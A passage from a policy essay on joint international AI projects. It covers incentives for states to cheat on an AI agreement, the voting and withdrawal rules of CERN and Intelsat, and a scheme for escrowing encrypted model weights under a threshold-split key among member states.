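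Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of whether two powers would stay in such an agreement. According to the summary by Petrie and colleagues, neither would gain by cheating if cheating gave at most a 75% chance of winning an AI race, a race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance. If the existing balance counts as 1 and both losing and catastrophe count as zero, cheating at those limits has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is close to break-even. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% would expect about 1.10 from cheating and be tempted to leave.

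### What CERN and Intelsat actually gave their members

Advocates of joint AI projects often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, but the two offered members very different rights. This section relies on general accounts of their founding agreements, so anyone drafting a treaty would need to check the texts.

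Each CERN member has one vote, although richer members pay more. Most decisions need only a majority, and no state can block the laboratory's work alone. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A state that leaves, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983, keeps the knowledge but gets no part of the accelerator. A similar publication rule for AI would require releasing model weights to every army as well as every member. Belfield considers CERN a poor guide for AI because particle physics has few military uses and frontier AI has many.

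CERN can also cut off foreign partners. It ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and hundreds of scientists working for Russian institutes lost their access. Russia was not a member, but it had helped build the laboratory's main accelerator and detectors.

Intelsat tied each member's votes to its investment, and its investment to its use of the system. Its American member, Comsat, began with about 61% of the shares. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, an important decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, regardless of their shares. The second route set k at n − 3 in the k-of-n formula, so a large investor that could defeat the first route alone still needed at least three other members to block a decision.

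This is a useful pattern for shared AI. It would protect Westland from a large partner that holds up every decision, and it would protect the large partner from many small ones with little money in the project. But Westland would have no veto of its own. Intelsat owned the satellites and members owned the ground stations on their territory, so a state that left kept its antennas, received a financial settlement and had to find other satellites.

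| Plan | Who may block what | Who holds the model | What a departing state has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to the founders | Left to the founders, with licences to members as an example | Left to the founders |
| MAGIC | No rule | The central facility | Discoveries already shared |
| Belfield | Washington decides after consulting allies | The American cluster, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | Whatever it has not yet contributed |
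| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China can each block mid-sized training runs and rule changes | Developers, with copies for the technical body on request | No right to the most important chips |
| CERN | A majority of members | No equivalent, since results are public | Published knowledge |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Four board members with over a third of the votes | No equivalent, since Intelsat owned the satellites | Its ground stations and a payment |

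### A copy in reserve

A founding agreement could protect members better than any of these plans by placing an encrypted copy of the weights in every member state and dividing the key among all of them. If the host cut its partners off, a large enough group of them could combine their shares of the key and run their own copies. Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to use chips to enforce a duty to share a model unless a trusted third party held the model in escrow. With a divided key, the members could fill that role together.

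A higher threshold for opening the copies strengthens the veto over use but weakens protection against a cut-off. Suppose nine members hold one share each, and opening the copies takes five shares. If Northland, the host, turns against the others, any five of the remaining eight can restore their service. But any five members can also open the model for a purpose the other four have forbidden. If opening it takes seven shares, three members can block a forbidden use, but a group that has lost its access needs seven of the eight members other than Northland to restore it.

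If unlocking a model takes more than one key share, a member that has fallen out with all the others cannot unlock it, because it holds only one. It would need its own unencrypted copy of the model, on chips that run without anybody's permission.
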